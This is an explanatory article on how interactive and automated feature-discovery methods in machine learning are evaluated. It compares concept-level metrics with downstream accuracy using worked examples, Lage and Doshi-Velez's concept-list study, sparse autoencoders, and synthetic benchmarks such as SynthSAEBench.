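# Did interactive feature discovery find the true concepts? Concept-level and downstream metrics compared

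## Concepts, features and the discovery loop

Interactive feature discovery is a group of machine-learning methods in which an algorithm proposes features that people can understand, and a person or a language model accepts, rejects or revises them. The accepted features are usually then used to make predictions. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will return within a month of discharge. Its records hold thousands of diagnosis and prescription codes, but it wants to base the prediction on a few properties that a nurse would recognise, such as "smokes" and "lives alone".

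A concept is a property that a person can name and check on a given input. A discovered feature is what the method returns, which may be a rule over codes, a direction inside a neural network, or a question in words. The literature uses these terms more loosely. Many papers use "feature" for the property itself, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, also includes concepts that have no human name. But people cannot accept or reject a property they cannot name, so interactive discovery works only with concepts that people can name.

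An evaluator can compare the discovered features with true concepts, meaning concepts fixed in advance as the right answer, or use the features for prediction and measure how good the predictions are. The second score often can't serve as an easier substitute for the first.

### Predicting a label through concepts

Most of these methods build a two-stage model. A function g maps an input x to a short list of concept values, and a function f maps those values to the label, so the prediction is f(g(x)). In the hospital example, g takes a record and returns one value for "smokes" and one for "lives alone", and f might simply compute their weighted sum. The rest of the record can affect the prediction only through those two values. Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, note that someone who wants to understand the whole model need only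 inspect f, provided that the outputs of g match that person's idea of the concepts.

The neural form of this design is the concept bottleneck model. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, build one by resizing one layer of an ordinary network to one unit per concept and adding a training penalty when a unit disagrees with the annotated concept. In their joint version, training minimises the label error plus λ times the concept errors. As λ approaches zero, the model reverts to an ordinary network. The layer keeps its size, but training no longer pushes the unit called "bone spur" to predict bone spurs.

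Koh and colleagues tested the design on knee x-rays, using ten clinical concepts to predict a severity grade, and on bird photographs, using 112 attributes to identify 200 species. On the x-rays, the joint model's typical error in the grade was slightly lower than an ordinary network's (0.418 against 0.441). On the birds, it named the wrong species 19.9 percent of the time, against 17.5 percent for the ordinary network, and got only 3.1 percent of the attributes wrong. So on these two datasets, the model learned good concepts with little or no loss of predictive accuracy. The bottleneck also allows intervention. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can overwrite that value and get a new prediction.

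All this requires concept annotations, which are scarce. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, point out that a task with m concepts multiplies the annotation cost by m. Of the 123 papers since 2020 that they counted, 72 used the same bird dataset. Some newer systems don't use annotators. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes one in which a language model lists the concepts and a pretrained image-and-text model scores how well each picture fits each concept. This saves labour, but it means nobody has checked that the values match the concepts they are named after, or that they are free of leakage, which is information about the label that a concept's predicted value carries beyond the concept itself.

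### Concepts as directions in a network

Each layer of an ordinary network turns an input into a list of numbers, the activation vector, with one number per neuron. A layer of 4,000 neurons therefore places every input at a point in a 4,000-dimensional space. If the network represents smoking, the information is somewhere in these numbers, but no neuron is labeled "smokes".

Researchers usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write the activation vector as x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ when concepts 1 and 2 are present, where x₁ and x₂ are the concepts' strengths and W₁ and W₂ are their directions. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models use for words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near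 "queen". Projecting an activation vector onto a concept's direction gives a single number for how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues call a direction a feature only if pushing the activations along it also changes the network's behaviour in the way the concept would suggest.

A person can define such a direction by giving examples. The method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) is to collect photographs of striped things and random photographs, run both sets through the network, and fit a straight boundary between the two groups of activation vectors. The direction perpendicular to that boundary represents "striped".

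How far the assumption holds is an open question. Barez and colleagues find good support for a weak version, in which directions are the best representation of some concepts, but many counterexamples to a strong version, which covers every concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that such a claim is well defined only for a particular model, a location in it, a definition of the feature and a dataset. A report that a method "found the smoking direction" should therefore specify all four.

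Single neurons would be the simplest directions to work with, since each is one axis of the space. But many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several concepts that people would consider unrelated. For example, one neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Elhage and colleagues explain this by superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. They trained a tiny network to represent five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were often present together, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 90 percent of the time, it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon, but they interfered with each other. Because neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, an input containing only concept 1 gives a reading of 1 on its own direction,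 but also 0.31 on each neighbour and −0.81 on each of the two far corners. Setting negative readings to zero, as many networks do, removes the far ones and leaves the 0.31s as noise. Each of the two axes corresponds to a neuron and picks up at least four of the five concepts, so neither neuron represents a single concept.

Researchers are again disputing whether large language models work this way. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early examples and estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles in one open language model have a single main function. A pole is a neuron's positive or negative activations taken separately. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study of another model, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) find that most neurons have one function or one that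 heavily outweighs the others, though some are truly mixed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. It finds that neurons often fire on unrelated inputs, but that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in only about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), covers 23 open models. Keeping a larger model's predictions nearly intact takes a smaller share of its neurons but a larger number of them, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. This means there are more neurons to read per prediction, but it does not affect the 90 percent estimate, which concerns how many meanings each neuron has.

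Mixing is a risk even if most neurons are clean, because a method may return any direction. Suppose it returns "cat plus car" and "cat minus car". Half the sum of the two readings gives "cat", and half the difference gives "car". An f that takes a weighted sum of its inputs will therefore predict exactly as well from the two mixtures as from the two concepts, so an evaluator cannot use label accuracy to distinguish them.

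### Sparse autoencoders

Unlike a concept bottleneck model, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not need anyone to supply the concepts. It is a small second network that rewrites each activation vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes a list of strengths z = σ(W_enc·h + b_enc), where σ is a simple nonlinear function, and its decoder reconstructs the vector as W_dec·z + b_dec. Standard training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of z, which pushes most strengths to zero. Each entry of the dictionary is called a latent, and its direction is one column of W_dec.

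The method assumes that if concepts are directions and only a few are active at a time, the most efficient way to reconstruct the activations is to find those directions. Training uses no labels or predefined concepts. The resulting latents, typically tens of thousands, are unnamed, so a person or a language model has to work out afterwards what each one responds to.

The result is harder to check than that of a bottleneck model. Chanin (2026) observes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers fall back on proxy metrics, which are scores used in place of a direct measure of concept recovery. It is also not settled whether the second network is worth training. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in one type of layer are as sparse a set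 of features as those from a sparse autoencoder.

### Propose, ask, update, repeat

Lage and Doshi-Velez's method is the simplest form of the discovery loop. Its g is one list of codes per concept, and a concept counts as present if any code on its list appears in the patient's record.

1. A clinician starts each list with one code, for instance "generalized anxiety" for the concept "anxiety".
2. The algorithm proposes another code for the list. It shortlists the codes that would most improve label accuracy, then picks the one that the clinician seems likeliest to accept, judging by earlier answers about similar codes.
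3. The clinician accepts or rejects it.
4. After an acceptance the algorithm adds the code to the list and refits f. After a rejection the list stays as it was, but the answer still informs later proposals.
5. The loop returns to step 2 until the feedback budget, the number and cost of answers the method may ask for, runs out.

Step 3 protects the concept. A clinician would refuse to add "other insomnia" to the "anxiety" list, because insomnia isn't anxiety. An algorithm that used only label accuracy would add it if it improved predictions of psychiatric outcomes, which it might well do.

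The question to be answered differs between methods. In some, it is whether an input is an example of the concept, as with the striped photographs. Lage and Doshi-Velez ask whether a feature belongs to a concept, partly to save time. They cite a 2006 user study in which labelling a feature took a fraction of the time of labelling an instance, and deciding from a full medical chart whether a patient has anxiety is slow. For latents and neurons, the natural question is whether a description is right. In the automated test that Chanin describes, one language model writes a label for a latent and a second uses the label to predict whether the latent will fire on new text.

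They also differ in who answers. The methods are ultimately meant for people, who are the most expensive to use. A simulated user is a program that answers from the known true concepts. Lage and Doshi-Velez used one in their experiments, and it accepted every proposed term that belonged to the concept. They leave open how accurately real people would answer. A language model is also cheap to use, but it can make mistakes, as a person can. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and gave these to a judge model, which used them to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Random text is easy to rule out, so a description that is somewhat too broad could pass this test but fail one built from near misses.

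### One example, two kinds of score

In the hospital example, suppose that 400 of 1,000 patients smoke and 500 live alone, and that the two are unrelated. Suppose also that 80 percent of patients in every group follow a simple rule: patients who smoke or live alone return, and the others don't. The true concepts are "smokes" and "lives alone", in the sense that they generated the labels.

One method finds both concepts, "lives alone" and "smokes", while another finds "lives alone" and "has a cough". Coughing is common among smokers (360 of 400) and rare among non-smokers (60 of 600), whether or not they live alone. Each method's model predicts a return if either of its features is present.

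| | "smokes" and "lives alone" | "has a cough" and "lives alone" |
|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | 80% | 77% |
| Concept recall | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Concept precision | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Agreement with "smokes" | 100% | 90% |
| Label accuracy in a flu season | 80% | 72% |

Label accuracy is a downstream metric, a score for a task done with the discovered features. It barely separates the models because their predictions differ for only 50 patients, who live with others and for whom cough is a misleading sign of whether they smoke. The first model predicts 40 of these patients correctly and the second predicts 10. In a test set of 200 patients, the models would disagree on about ten, and an eight-to-two split could easily be due to chance.

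The next three rows are concept-level metrics, which compare discovered features with true concepts. Concept recall is the share of true concepts that the method found, and concept precision is the share of its features that match a true concept. The fourth row is concept accuracy, the share of patients for whom the feature gives the same answer as the concept it is supposed to capture. The feature "has a cough" scores 90 percent, which seems high, and a lenient matching rule would count it as a match. Koh and colleagues warn that a model that has learned a spurious correlation can still reach high concept accuracy on a skewed validation set.

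The second model is good enough for most of the year if the hospital only wants to know how many beds to keep free, but relying on its concepts causes problems. A manager who looks at the model may conclude that coughs cause readmissions, and spend money on chest clinics that would be better spent on helping patients quit smoking. Even the right concept would not settle where to spend the money, because, as Koh and colleagues stress, a bottleneck model can exploit a concept that predicts the label without causing it. The concepts also limit what a nurse can correct. If a patient smokes but has no cough and lives with his wife, the model predicts that he will stay well. The nurse may know that he smokes, but his cough value is already correct and the model has no input for smoking.

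Trust is the last thing to suffer, and the damage to it is the hardest to see. In a flu season when 40 percent of non-smokers cough, the second model's label accuracy drops to about 72 percent, while the first model's stays at 80. The hospital could not have told from the original accuracy figures which of the two models it had bought.

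## A complete evaluation worked through: concepts built from user feedback

The hospital example came with its true concepts, so we could compute both kinds of score by counting. Real datasets seldom include them, so in 2020 Lage and Doshi-Velez wrote down concepts for two real datasets themselves and then scored their method both ways. Their study is an early one of this kind and is small enough to follow from start to finish. They wrote it up first as *Human-in-the-Loop Learning of Interpretable and Intuitive Representations* (2020), a paper for a July workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, and then as a longer paper that December. This section describes the December version except where it names the workshop paper.

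The inputs are rows of a table, not network activations. Each row is a patient or a restaurant, and each column counts how often one diagnosis code, prescription or word occurs in that row's record. Lage and Doshi-Velez call these columns features, but in the terms used so far, a discovered feature is the list of columns the method finally returns for a concept.

### From one seed code to a list

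The method keeps its lists in a matrix A of zeros and ones, with one row per code and one column per concept. The entry A_ij is 1 if code i is on the list for concept j. If x_i is the number of times code i occurs in a patient's record, the rule that any listed code makes the concept present becomes

c_j = 1 if Σ_i A_ij·x_i ≥ 1, and c_j = 0 otherwise.

A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the concept values into a probability, then predicts the label.

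The aim is to get the highest label accuracy possible with "intuitive" lists. No formula can tell whether a list is intuitive, so Lage and Doshi-Velez call a list intuitive if the user has accepted every code on it. After the user's own seed, a code is added only if the user accepts it, so the list meets this definition at every step. But the definition applies only to codes on the list, so a list can meet it while missing most of its concept's codes.

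To choose a proposal, the algorithm computes two scores for every code it has not yet tried for the current concept. The predictiveness score is the label accuracy the model would have if the code were added to the list and the regression weights stayed the same. Computing this score for all the candidates took about two seconds per proposal on the restaurant data, which is fast enough for interactive use.

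The acceptance score estimates how the user will answer. It comes from a graph that links each pair of codes by their Jaccard similarity J, roughly the number of patients who have both codes divided by the number who have either. For a candidate code i and a possible answer a (1 for accept, 0 for reject), the score is proportional to

exp(−½ Σ J(i, i′)·(a − a_i′)²),

where the sum runs over the codes i′ that already have an answer a_i′ for this concept. An answer scores badly if it differs from the answers to similar codes. Suppose the user has accepted "clonazepam" for anxiety and rejected "other insomnia", and the candidate "lorazepam" has similarity 0.5 to the first and 0.1 to the second. "Accept" then scores exp(−0.05) = 0.95 and "reject" scores exp(−0.25) = 0.78, which makes the chance of acceptance 0.95/(0.95 + 0.78), or 55 percent. With the two similarities swapped it would be 45 percent.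 (Anyone who reimplements the method should take the formula from the workshop paper. The December paper prints it without the minus sign, which would reverse the ranking.)

The combining rule takes the k codes with the highest predictiveness scores and proposes the one with the highest acceptance score. The choice depends only on predictiveness when k is 1 and only on the acceptance score when k covers every code. Lage and Doshi-Velez set k to 5 percent of the columns, which is about 61 words in the restaurant data and 49 codes in the psychiatric data.

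All of this relies on columns that already have names, such as "lorazepam", which a psychiatrist would recognize. Neurons and latents have no names, so the tool in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) shows a written explanation of each latent and the passages that activate it most, next to the controls for annotating and merging latents. The explanation may be poor. *ConceptViz* (2025), which presents a similar tool, describes a user who was looking for superheroes and found a promising latent nearby. When tested, the latent responded to entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter but not to traditional heroes such as Hercules. Evaluation is also harder, because a simulated user needs a list of the latents that belong to a concept such as "anxiety", and nobody can write that list in advance for 30,000 unnamed latents.

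### A toy example in which the two metrics agree

Lage and Doshi-Velez first tried the combining rule on artificial data where they expected either score alone to fail. Each concept has four codes, in two pairs. The codes in a pair usually occur together, but the pairs are unrelated, much as type I and type II diabetes affect different groups of patients. Two of the concepts also have the same effect on the label. Each concept's list starts with one code, and the method may make four proposals per concept, so it can make one wrong proposal and still find the three missing codes.

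With the acceptance score alone, the method finds the seed's partner but then has to guess, because the other pair resembles nothing the user has judged. With the predictiveness score alone, it finds one code of the other pair, then wastes two proposals on codes from the concept with the same effect, which would improve the predictions just as much. It then finds the second code of the pair but has no proposals left for the seed's partner. The combined rule stops proposing codes from the wrong concept after one rejection and completes the list.

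| Proposals ranked by | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| Predictiveness only | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| Acceptance only | 89.2% | 85.8% |

Both metrics rank the three variants in the same order. This is expected here because the true concepts generate the labels, and a more complete list improves both scores.

### Restaurants and psychiatric patients

The first real dataset covers 7,496 restaurants on the review site Yelp, with counts of how often each of 1,228 words appears in their reviews. The task is to tell restaurants averaging at least four stars from those averaging at most two. The second dataset covers 9,802 patients with depression and 989 codes, and the task is to predict whether a patient will get an atypical antipsychotic within a year of the first antidepressant. In both datasets the two labels are equally common, so guessing gives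 50 percent accuracy.

Neither dataset comes with concepts, so Lage compiled them by hand, with advice from a psychiatrist on the clinical ones. The three Yelp concepts are "mention of service", "positive ambiance" and "positive food texture". The first is a list of 23 words such as "waiter" and "refill". The four psychiatric concepts are anxiety, addiction, hospital or emergency visits, and being female. Lage and Doshi-Velez deleted the recorded gender, so the method has to build that last concept from other codes, such as those for childbirth. The concepts are true in the sense that the simulated user's answers are based on them, but they did not generate the labels.

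Each method ran 25 times from different randomly chosen sets of seed codes, with ten proposals per concept, so a run used at most 30 answers on Yelp and 40 on the psychiatric data. Two rival concept methods also relied on user feedback. In one, active learning, the user says whether a concept applies to a whole restaurant or patient, and a sparse classifier learns the concept from these answers. The other, a topic model, groups words that tend to occur together, and the user says whether a proposed word should anchor a topic. The last three rows of the table show ordinary predictors that don't use concepts.

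| Method | Yelp: label accuracy | Yelp: concept accuracy | Psychiatric: label accuracy | Psychiatric: concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lage and Doshi-Velez | 78.0% | 70.7% | 60.6% | 77.8% |
| Topic model | 81.1% | 59.6% | 61.1% | 64.8% |
| Active learning | 75.3% | 61.2% | 58.1% | 59.8% |
| Sparse logistic regression | 69.6% | – | 58.8% | – |
| Neural network | 90.9% | – | 63.5% | – |
| Random forest | 93.5% | – | 67.0% | – |

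On Yelp, the topic model has the best label accuracy of the three concept methods and the worst concept accuracy. Someone who had only the label scores would choose it and get a "food texture" topic whose top five words include "vegas". The 3.1-point difference in label accuracy is about three times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. On the psychiatric data, the two methods' label accuracies are too close to distinguish (61.1 and 60.6 percent), but their concept accuracies differ by 13 points.

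The comparison isn't quite even, though, because the topic model and the active-learning method pass concept probabilities to the regression, while Lage and Doshi-Velez's method passes only yes or no. Probabilities can carry more information about the label, an advantage the December paper acknowledges. To compute the topic model's concept accuracy, Lage and Doshi-Velez converted its probabilities to yes or no, counting a topic as present above 0.1. The topic model's concept accuracy and downstream score therefore describe different versions of its concepts, and another cut-off might have given a different concept accuracy.

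The random forest and the neural network, which don't use concepts, do much better on Yelp than the concept methods. The random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, reaches 93.5 percent but has no concepts to score. The neural network is a more informative comparison because its hidden layer has only as many units as there are concepts. With three units that need not match any named concept, it reaches 90.9 percent on Yelp, compared with 78.0 for three named concepts. The logistic regression scores lower than the concept methods on Yelp partly because Lage and Doshi-Velez limited it to about as many words as there are concepts. In the workshop paper, they also ran a logistic regression with as many inputs as their method had proposals, and it beat the method on both datasets (76.4 against 75.6 percent, and 64.1 against 60.4).

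The simulated user accepts only words from a concept's true list, so a learned list is always part of the true one. If a true concept is present whenever any word on its full list occurs, then every error behind the method's 70.7 percent on Yelp is a miss, where the concept is present but no word on the learned list occurs. Some lists stayed very short. In the Yelp run with the highest concept accuracy, the list for "mention of service" contains only "reservation". That must be the seed, so the user accepted none of the proposals for this concept.

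It would also help to know how common the true concepts are. Lage and Doshi-Velez kept only words that occur in the reviews of 10 to 25 percent of restaurants. If all 23 service words met that condition and occurred independently, at least 91 percent of restaurants would have at least one in their reviews. The real share is probably lower, because words cluster in restaurants with many reviews. Still, a feature set to "yes" for every restaurant might score well on this concept, and neither version of the paper reports that score.

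### True words that lower label accuracy

Lage and Doshi-Velez also checked whether a user could do without the algorithm. They built the lists by adding codes drawn at random from the true ones until the lists were complete. On the psychiatric data, the random lists needed up to about 50 codes per concept to overtake the method's label accuracy. By then, three of the four lists had long been complete. On Yelp, the random lists never came close to the method's accuracy, even when they contained every true word.

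So on Yelp, the true concepts predict the rating worse than the method's incomplete versions of them, despite having perfect concept accuracy. Lage and Doshi-Velez suggest that some words belong to a concept but hurt the predictions, and that their method avoids adding these words. The any-word rule may be part of the reason, because a long enough list makes "mention of service" true of nearly every restaurant, and the concept can then no longer separate good restaurants from bad ones.

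The workshop paper uses the same Yelp word lists but reports that about five random words per concept were enough to match the method. In that version, a concept counts as present only if its words occur a minimum number of times, which the method learns by trying values from 1 to 20. A long list therefore doesn't necessarily make the concept present everywhere. The psychiatric test also differed. It used seven concepts instead of four, and four random codes were enough. So the December finding may be due more to the form of g than to the concepts.

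### Hand-made concepts and one real user

The choice of concepts favours the method. Lage picked concepts that were reasonably predictive, and excluded several seed codes that often left a concept with too little weight for additions to its list to make a difference. The paper argues that a real user would check this too. But the experiments do not test what happens when a user cares about a concept that has little to do with the label, and the simulated user never makes a mistake.

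The December paper has no test with real users. The workshop paper has one, with a single practising psychiatrist who used the tool on three concepts, insomnia, anxiety and overweight, during a Zoom interview. The psychiatrist described most decisions as "almost instantaneous because it fits a mental model". The difficult decisions involved codes that are associated with a concept without clearly belonging to it, such as "group psychotherapy" for anxiety and "type II diabetes" for overweight. The finished list for "overweight" contains two codes for type II diabetes and the diabetes drug glyburide, so a thin patient with diabetes who takes glyburide would count as overweight.

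The session did not measure concept accuracy because nobody had written down beforehand which codes the psychiatrist would consider part of "overweight". The session is evidence that such questions are easy to answer, but not that the answers lead to the right concepts. Lage's *Curriculum vitae*, from about 2022, lists no later version of the method. Newer systems do involve clinicians. *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) presents one in which experts review yes-or-no questions that an AI agent drafts from clinical notes.

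### Choosing settings without validation concepts

The usual way to choose a setting such as k is to try several values on validation data and keep the best. Lage and Doshi-Velez had labeled validation patients but no validation concepts (concepts with known lists that are kept out of the final test), so they fixed k at 5 percent in advance. They later tried 1, 10 and 25 percent, and 5 percent turned out to be reasonable on both datasets. However, this check relied on the test concepts, which a real user of the method would not have.

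Using label accuracy instead to decide how much weight to give the user's answers could make the concepts much less accurate, because it would favor ignoring those answers. For example, in the workshop paper, Lage and Doshi-Velez ran a variant that adds every proposed code without asking the user. On Yelp, label accuracy rose from 75.6 to 85.4 percent, while concept accuracy fell from 80.6 to 75.9. On the psychiatric data, label accuracy rose from 60.4 to 64.8 percent, while concept accuracy fell from 81.1 to 63.4.

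Some researchers nevertheless tune concept models this way. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) reports choosing settings by the F1 score for the label, which combines precision and recall. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) plots label accuracy against the number of concepts a user has corrected and picks the settings with the largest area under the curve. This criterion also takes some account of the concepts, because a model should gain little from corrections if its label predictor makes little use of them, but it requires the concepts' true values for the validation inputs.

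With activations, there may be no labels of any kind, and reconstruction error, the obvious substitute, can also mislead. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, studied the setting that determines how many latents of a sparse autoencoder are active at once. They generated artificial activations from 50 known directions, of which 11 were active on average, and trained an autoencoder that could use only five latents at a time. Its latents mixed directions that tend to occur together, yet it had a lower reconstruction error (2.73) than an autoencoder they built from the correct directions and held to the same limit (4.88).

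They propose checking the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of dictionary directions, which requires no labels. Latents that mix the same concepts point in more similar directions, so the average should be lowest when there is little mixing. In the artificial data, it was lowest at the correct setting. In one of the real language models they tested, it barely changed over a wide range of settings, and they recommend the check mainly for ruling out settings that are clearly too low.

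Interactive methods have a further problem, which Lüth, Bungert and colleagues (2023) call the validation paradox in *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation*. Each setting leads to different questions, so comparing settings requires a separate set of answers for each, even though the method is meant to reduce the number of answers needed. Comparing four values of k on the psychiatric data could take four sessions of 40 answers. Their solution is to choose the configuration on datasets that already have labels, then test it unchanged on datasets not used to choose it. The animal sound labelling challenge reported in *BioDCASE* (2026) missed this second step. Its test recordings came from the same datasets as the development data, so the ranking cannot show whether a configuration would work at a new site.

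Settings do not always transfer well, as research on disentangled representations shows. In such a representation, a network should give each underlying property of an image, such as shape or colour, its own number. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) found that settings carried over from elsewhere beat a random choice only 59.3 percent of the time, where 50 percent would be no help. Results varied so much between training runs that a good run with bad settings could easily beat a bad run with the best ones. Fixing settings in advance does not fully solve the problem either. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) argues that if one of several fixed settings scores well with one random seed, this proves that a good model exists but doesn't tell a practitioner how to find it.

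A small number of concept labels may be enough to choose between models. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained thousands of models on four image datasets and ranked them using only 100 labelled images. For two of the three measures they tried, this ranking generally agreed well with scores from 10,000 test images. It still agreed well when they made a tenth of the labels random or reduced each property to at most five coarse values, and somewhat less well when they labelled only two of the properties. They advise labelling more properties roughly rather than fewer precisely. The images were simple, with known properties, and no user was answering questions, so 100 labels may not be enough for interactive feature discovery. For Lage and Doshi-Velez's method, the equivalent would be to write complete lists for one or two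 extra concepts before the study and use them only to choose k.

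## Choosing the concepts that count as true

An evaluator must decide which concepts count as true before scoring a method against them. Lage and Doshi-Velez wrote theirs by hand, so their concept accuracy measured agreement with what a researcher, advised by a psychiatrist, meant by "anxiety". They could also have asked which properties of patients lead doctors to prescribe an antipsychotic, or which ones a trained network uses to predict the prescription, and these questions may have different answers.

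### Three meanings of "true concept"

A true concept can be the concept in a user's mind, the variable that generated the label, or a feature that a network computes with. In the hospital example, the nurse's concept of smoking was also the variable that generated the labels, so there was no need to choose between those two definitions.

Suppose instead that the three differ. To the nurse, "smokes" means that the patient smokes now. The risk of a return rises only with at least twenty years of smoking, even if the patient has since quit. A network trained on the records computes whether a record contains any tobacco code, which is true for everyone who has ever smoked. Of 1,000 patients, 250 smoke and have done so for at least twenty years, 150 smoke but started more recently, 150 quit after at least twenty years, and 450 never smoked. The table shows how often three possible discovered features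 agree with each kind of true concept.

| Discovered feature | Nurse's concept | Variable behind the label | Network's feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| "smokes now" | 100% | 70% | 85% |
| "smoked for twenty years" | 70% | 100% | 85% |
| "has a tobacco code" | 85% | 85% | 100% |

Each feature matches one standard perfectly but is wrong about 150 or 300 patients by the others. A claim that a method found the true concept therefore means little unless the evaluator says which standard the test used.

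Which kind of concept should count as true depends on what the features are for. A nurse who will correct the model's inputs needs features that match her own concepts. A manager who wants to prevent readmissions needs the variable that determines the label. An auditor who wants to know what an existing network relies on needs the feature the network uses, even if it looks odd.

### Kinds of ground truth

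No single test fixes all three. The usual sources of ground truth differ in what they settle.

| Ground truth | What the evaluator knows | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Real inputs with human annotations | What the annotators answered | What generated the label, and what a network uses |
| Real inputs with simulated labels | The rule that generated the label | Whether real labels follow such a rule |
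| Generated inputs with planted attributes | Each input's attributes and the label rule | What a network trained on these inputs uses |
| Synthetic activations | Every direction, and when it is active | Whether real networks have this structure |
| Networks trained on games | The state of the game at every move | How the network describes that state |

Human annotations are the most common choice for concept bottleneck models, and they have known flaws. In their survey of 123 papers, Skirzyński and colleagues checked the ten most used datasets. Six contain annotator errors or uncertainty, though they could not check the knee x-rays for annotator errors. Five have missing values, and eight include subjective concepts. All ten have at least one of these problems, and the bird dataset that dominates the field has all three.

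Random annotation errors lower scores but keep their order. If annotators err at random on 10 percent of inputs, a feature that is always right scores 90 percent, and one that is right 95 percent of the time scores 86 percent. Systematic errors are worse because they can change the order. If annotators tend to call any face with visible teeth "smiling", a feature that makes the same mistake will score higher than a correct one.

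The evaluator must decide how to treat missing values. The bird annotations include "not visible", and the labels of one chest x-ray dataset include "not mentioned". Counting these as "absent" penalises a feature that correctly infers a hidden property from the rest of the picture. Whole concepts can also be missing, since most of these datasets were built for other purposes and nobody knows whether their concept lists are complete. A method loses concept precision when it finds a real property that nobody annotated, so annotated data is better evidence about recall than about precision.

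Simulating the labels removes part of the uncertainty. An evaluator can take real hospital records and compute a made-up readmission label from the recorded smoking status and living situation. The inputs keep their natural correlations, such as the one between smoking and coughing, and the evaluator knows which variables determine the label. But the test can't show that real readmissions depend on these variables, and the recorded values may still be wrong.

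Generating the inputs as well removes annotation errors. Skirzyński and colleagues, for example, generate cartoon robots from a chosen list of body parts and compute each robot's type from those parts. The evaluator can then deliberately add errors or gaps to the annotations and measure their effect. Skirzyński and colleagues warn that such simplified tasks may overstate how well a method would do on real data, and they expect a finding to apply to a real task only if that task shares the mechanism behind the finding.

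### Networks that play board games

Neither kind of generated data shows what a network uses in its computations. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) tried to get closer to that with board games. It used two existing small language models trained only on lists of moves, one from 16 million human chess games and the other from 20 million random Othello games. Neither model receives a picture of the board, but the chess model produces a legal move 99.8 percent of the time, and a simple linear classifier can read the positions of the pieces from its activations. Karvonen and colleagues inferred that the models keep track of the board, whose true state a program can compute at every move.

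They then listed properties that a good sparse autoencoder should find. For chess, the basic list has 768 entries, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares, such as "white knight on f3". To calculate coverage, they found the latent that best detects each property, measured how well it does so, and averaged the results over the list.

One of the latents Karvonen and colleagues found shows the weakness of this approach. It detects a knight on f3 that belongs to the player whose turn it is, but their list of concepts distinguishes knights by colour. Suppose White's knight is on f3 as often on Black's turns as on White's, and black knights rarely get there. The latent would then detect only half of the positions with a white knight on f3, and its F1 score would be about 0.67. If the network keeps track of "my knight" and "your knight", a latent that captured this exactly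 would still get a mediocre score. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are sensitive to researchers' preconceptions.

Game networks may also be a poor guide to language models. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that far more latents are active at once in an Othello network than in language models. In some late layers, nearly 128 were active, which is the dimension of the activations. Sparse autoencoders rely on few concepts being active at a time, so their success or failure on Othello may not predict how they do on language models.

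### Synthetic activations: the SynthSAEBench generator

An evaluator can also generate the activations directly, without a network. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides the most detailed generator of this kind. The standard version has 16,384 true concepts, each with its own direction in a 768-dimensional space.

1. It draws a random number for every concept from a bell curve. The numbers share 25 random factors, which makes some concepts slightly more likely to occur together.
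2. It makes a concept active if its number exceeds a threshold. The thresholds give the concepts very unequal firing rates, from 40 percent of samples for the most common to 0.05 percent for the rarest. For a rate of 40 percent the threshold is 0.25 standard deviations above the mean, and for 0.05 percent it is 3.29.
3. It applies a hierarchy. There are 128 trees, each with one root, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren, which makes 10,880 concepts in trees. The generator switches off any child whose parent is inactive, as "golden retriever" should be off when "dog" is. If several siblings are active, it keeps one at random. (It raises the children's rates in step 2 to make up for these losses.)
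4. It gives each active concept a strength, on average between 4 and 5, and scales a child's strength by how strongly its parent is active.
5. It multiplies each active concept's direction by its strength and adds the results, plus a small constant vector.

On average, 34 concepts are active in a sample. Since 16,384 directions can't all be at right angles in 768 dimensions, they interfere. The average direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour, so a concept with strength 5 raises or lowers that neighbour's reading by about 0.75. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion concepts would be about this crowded in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model.

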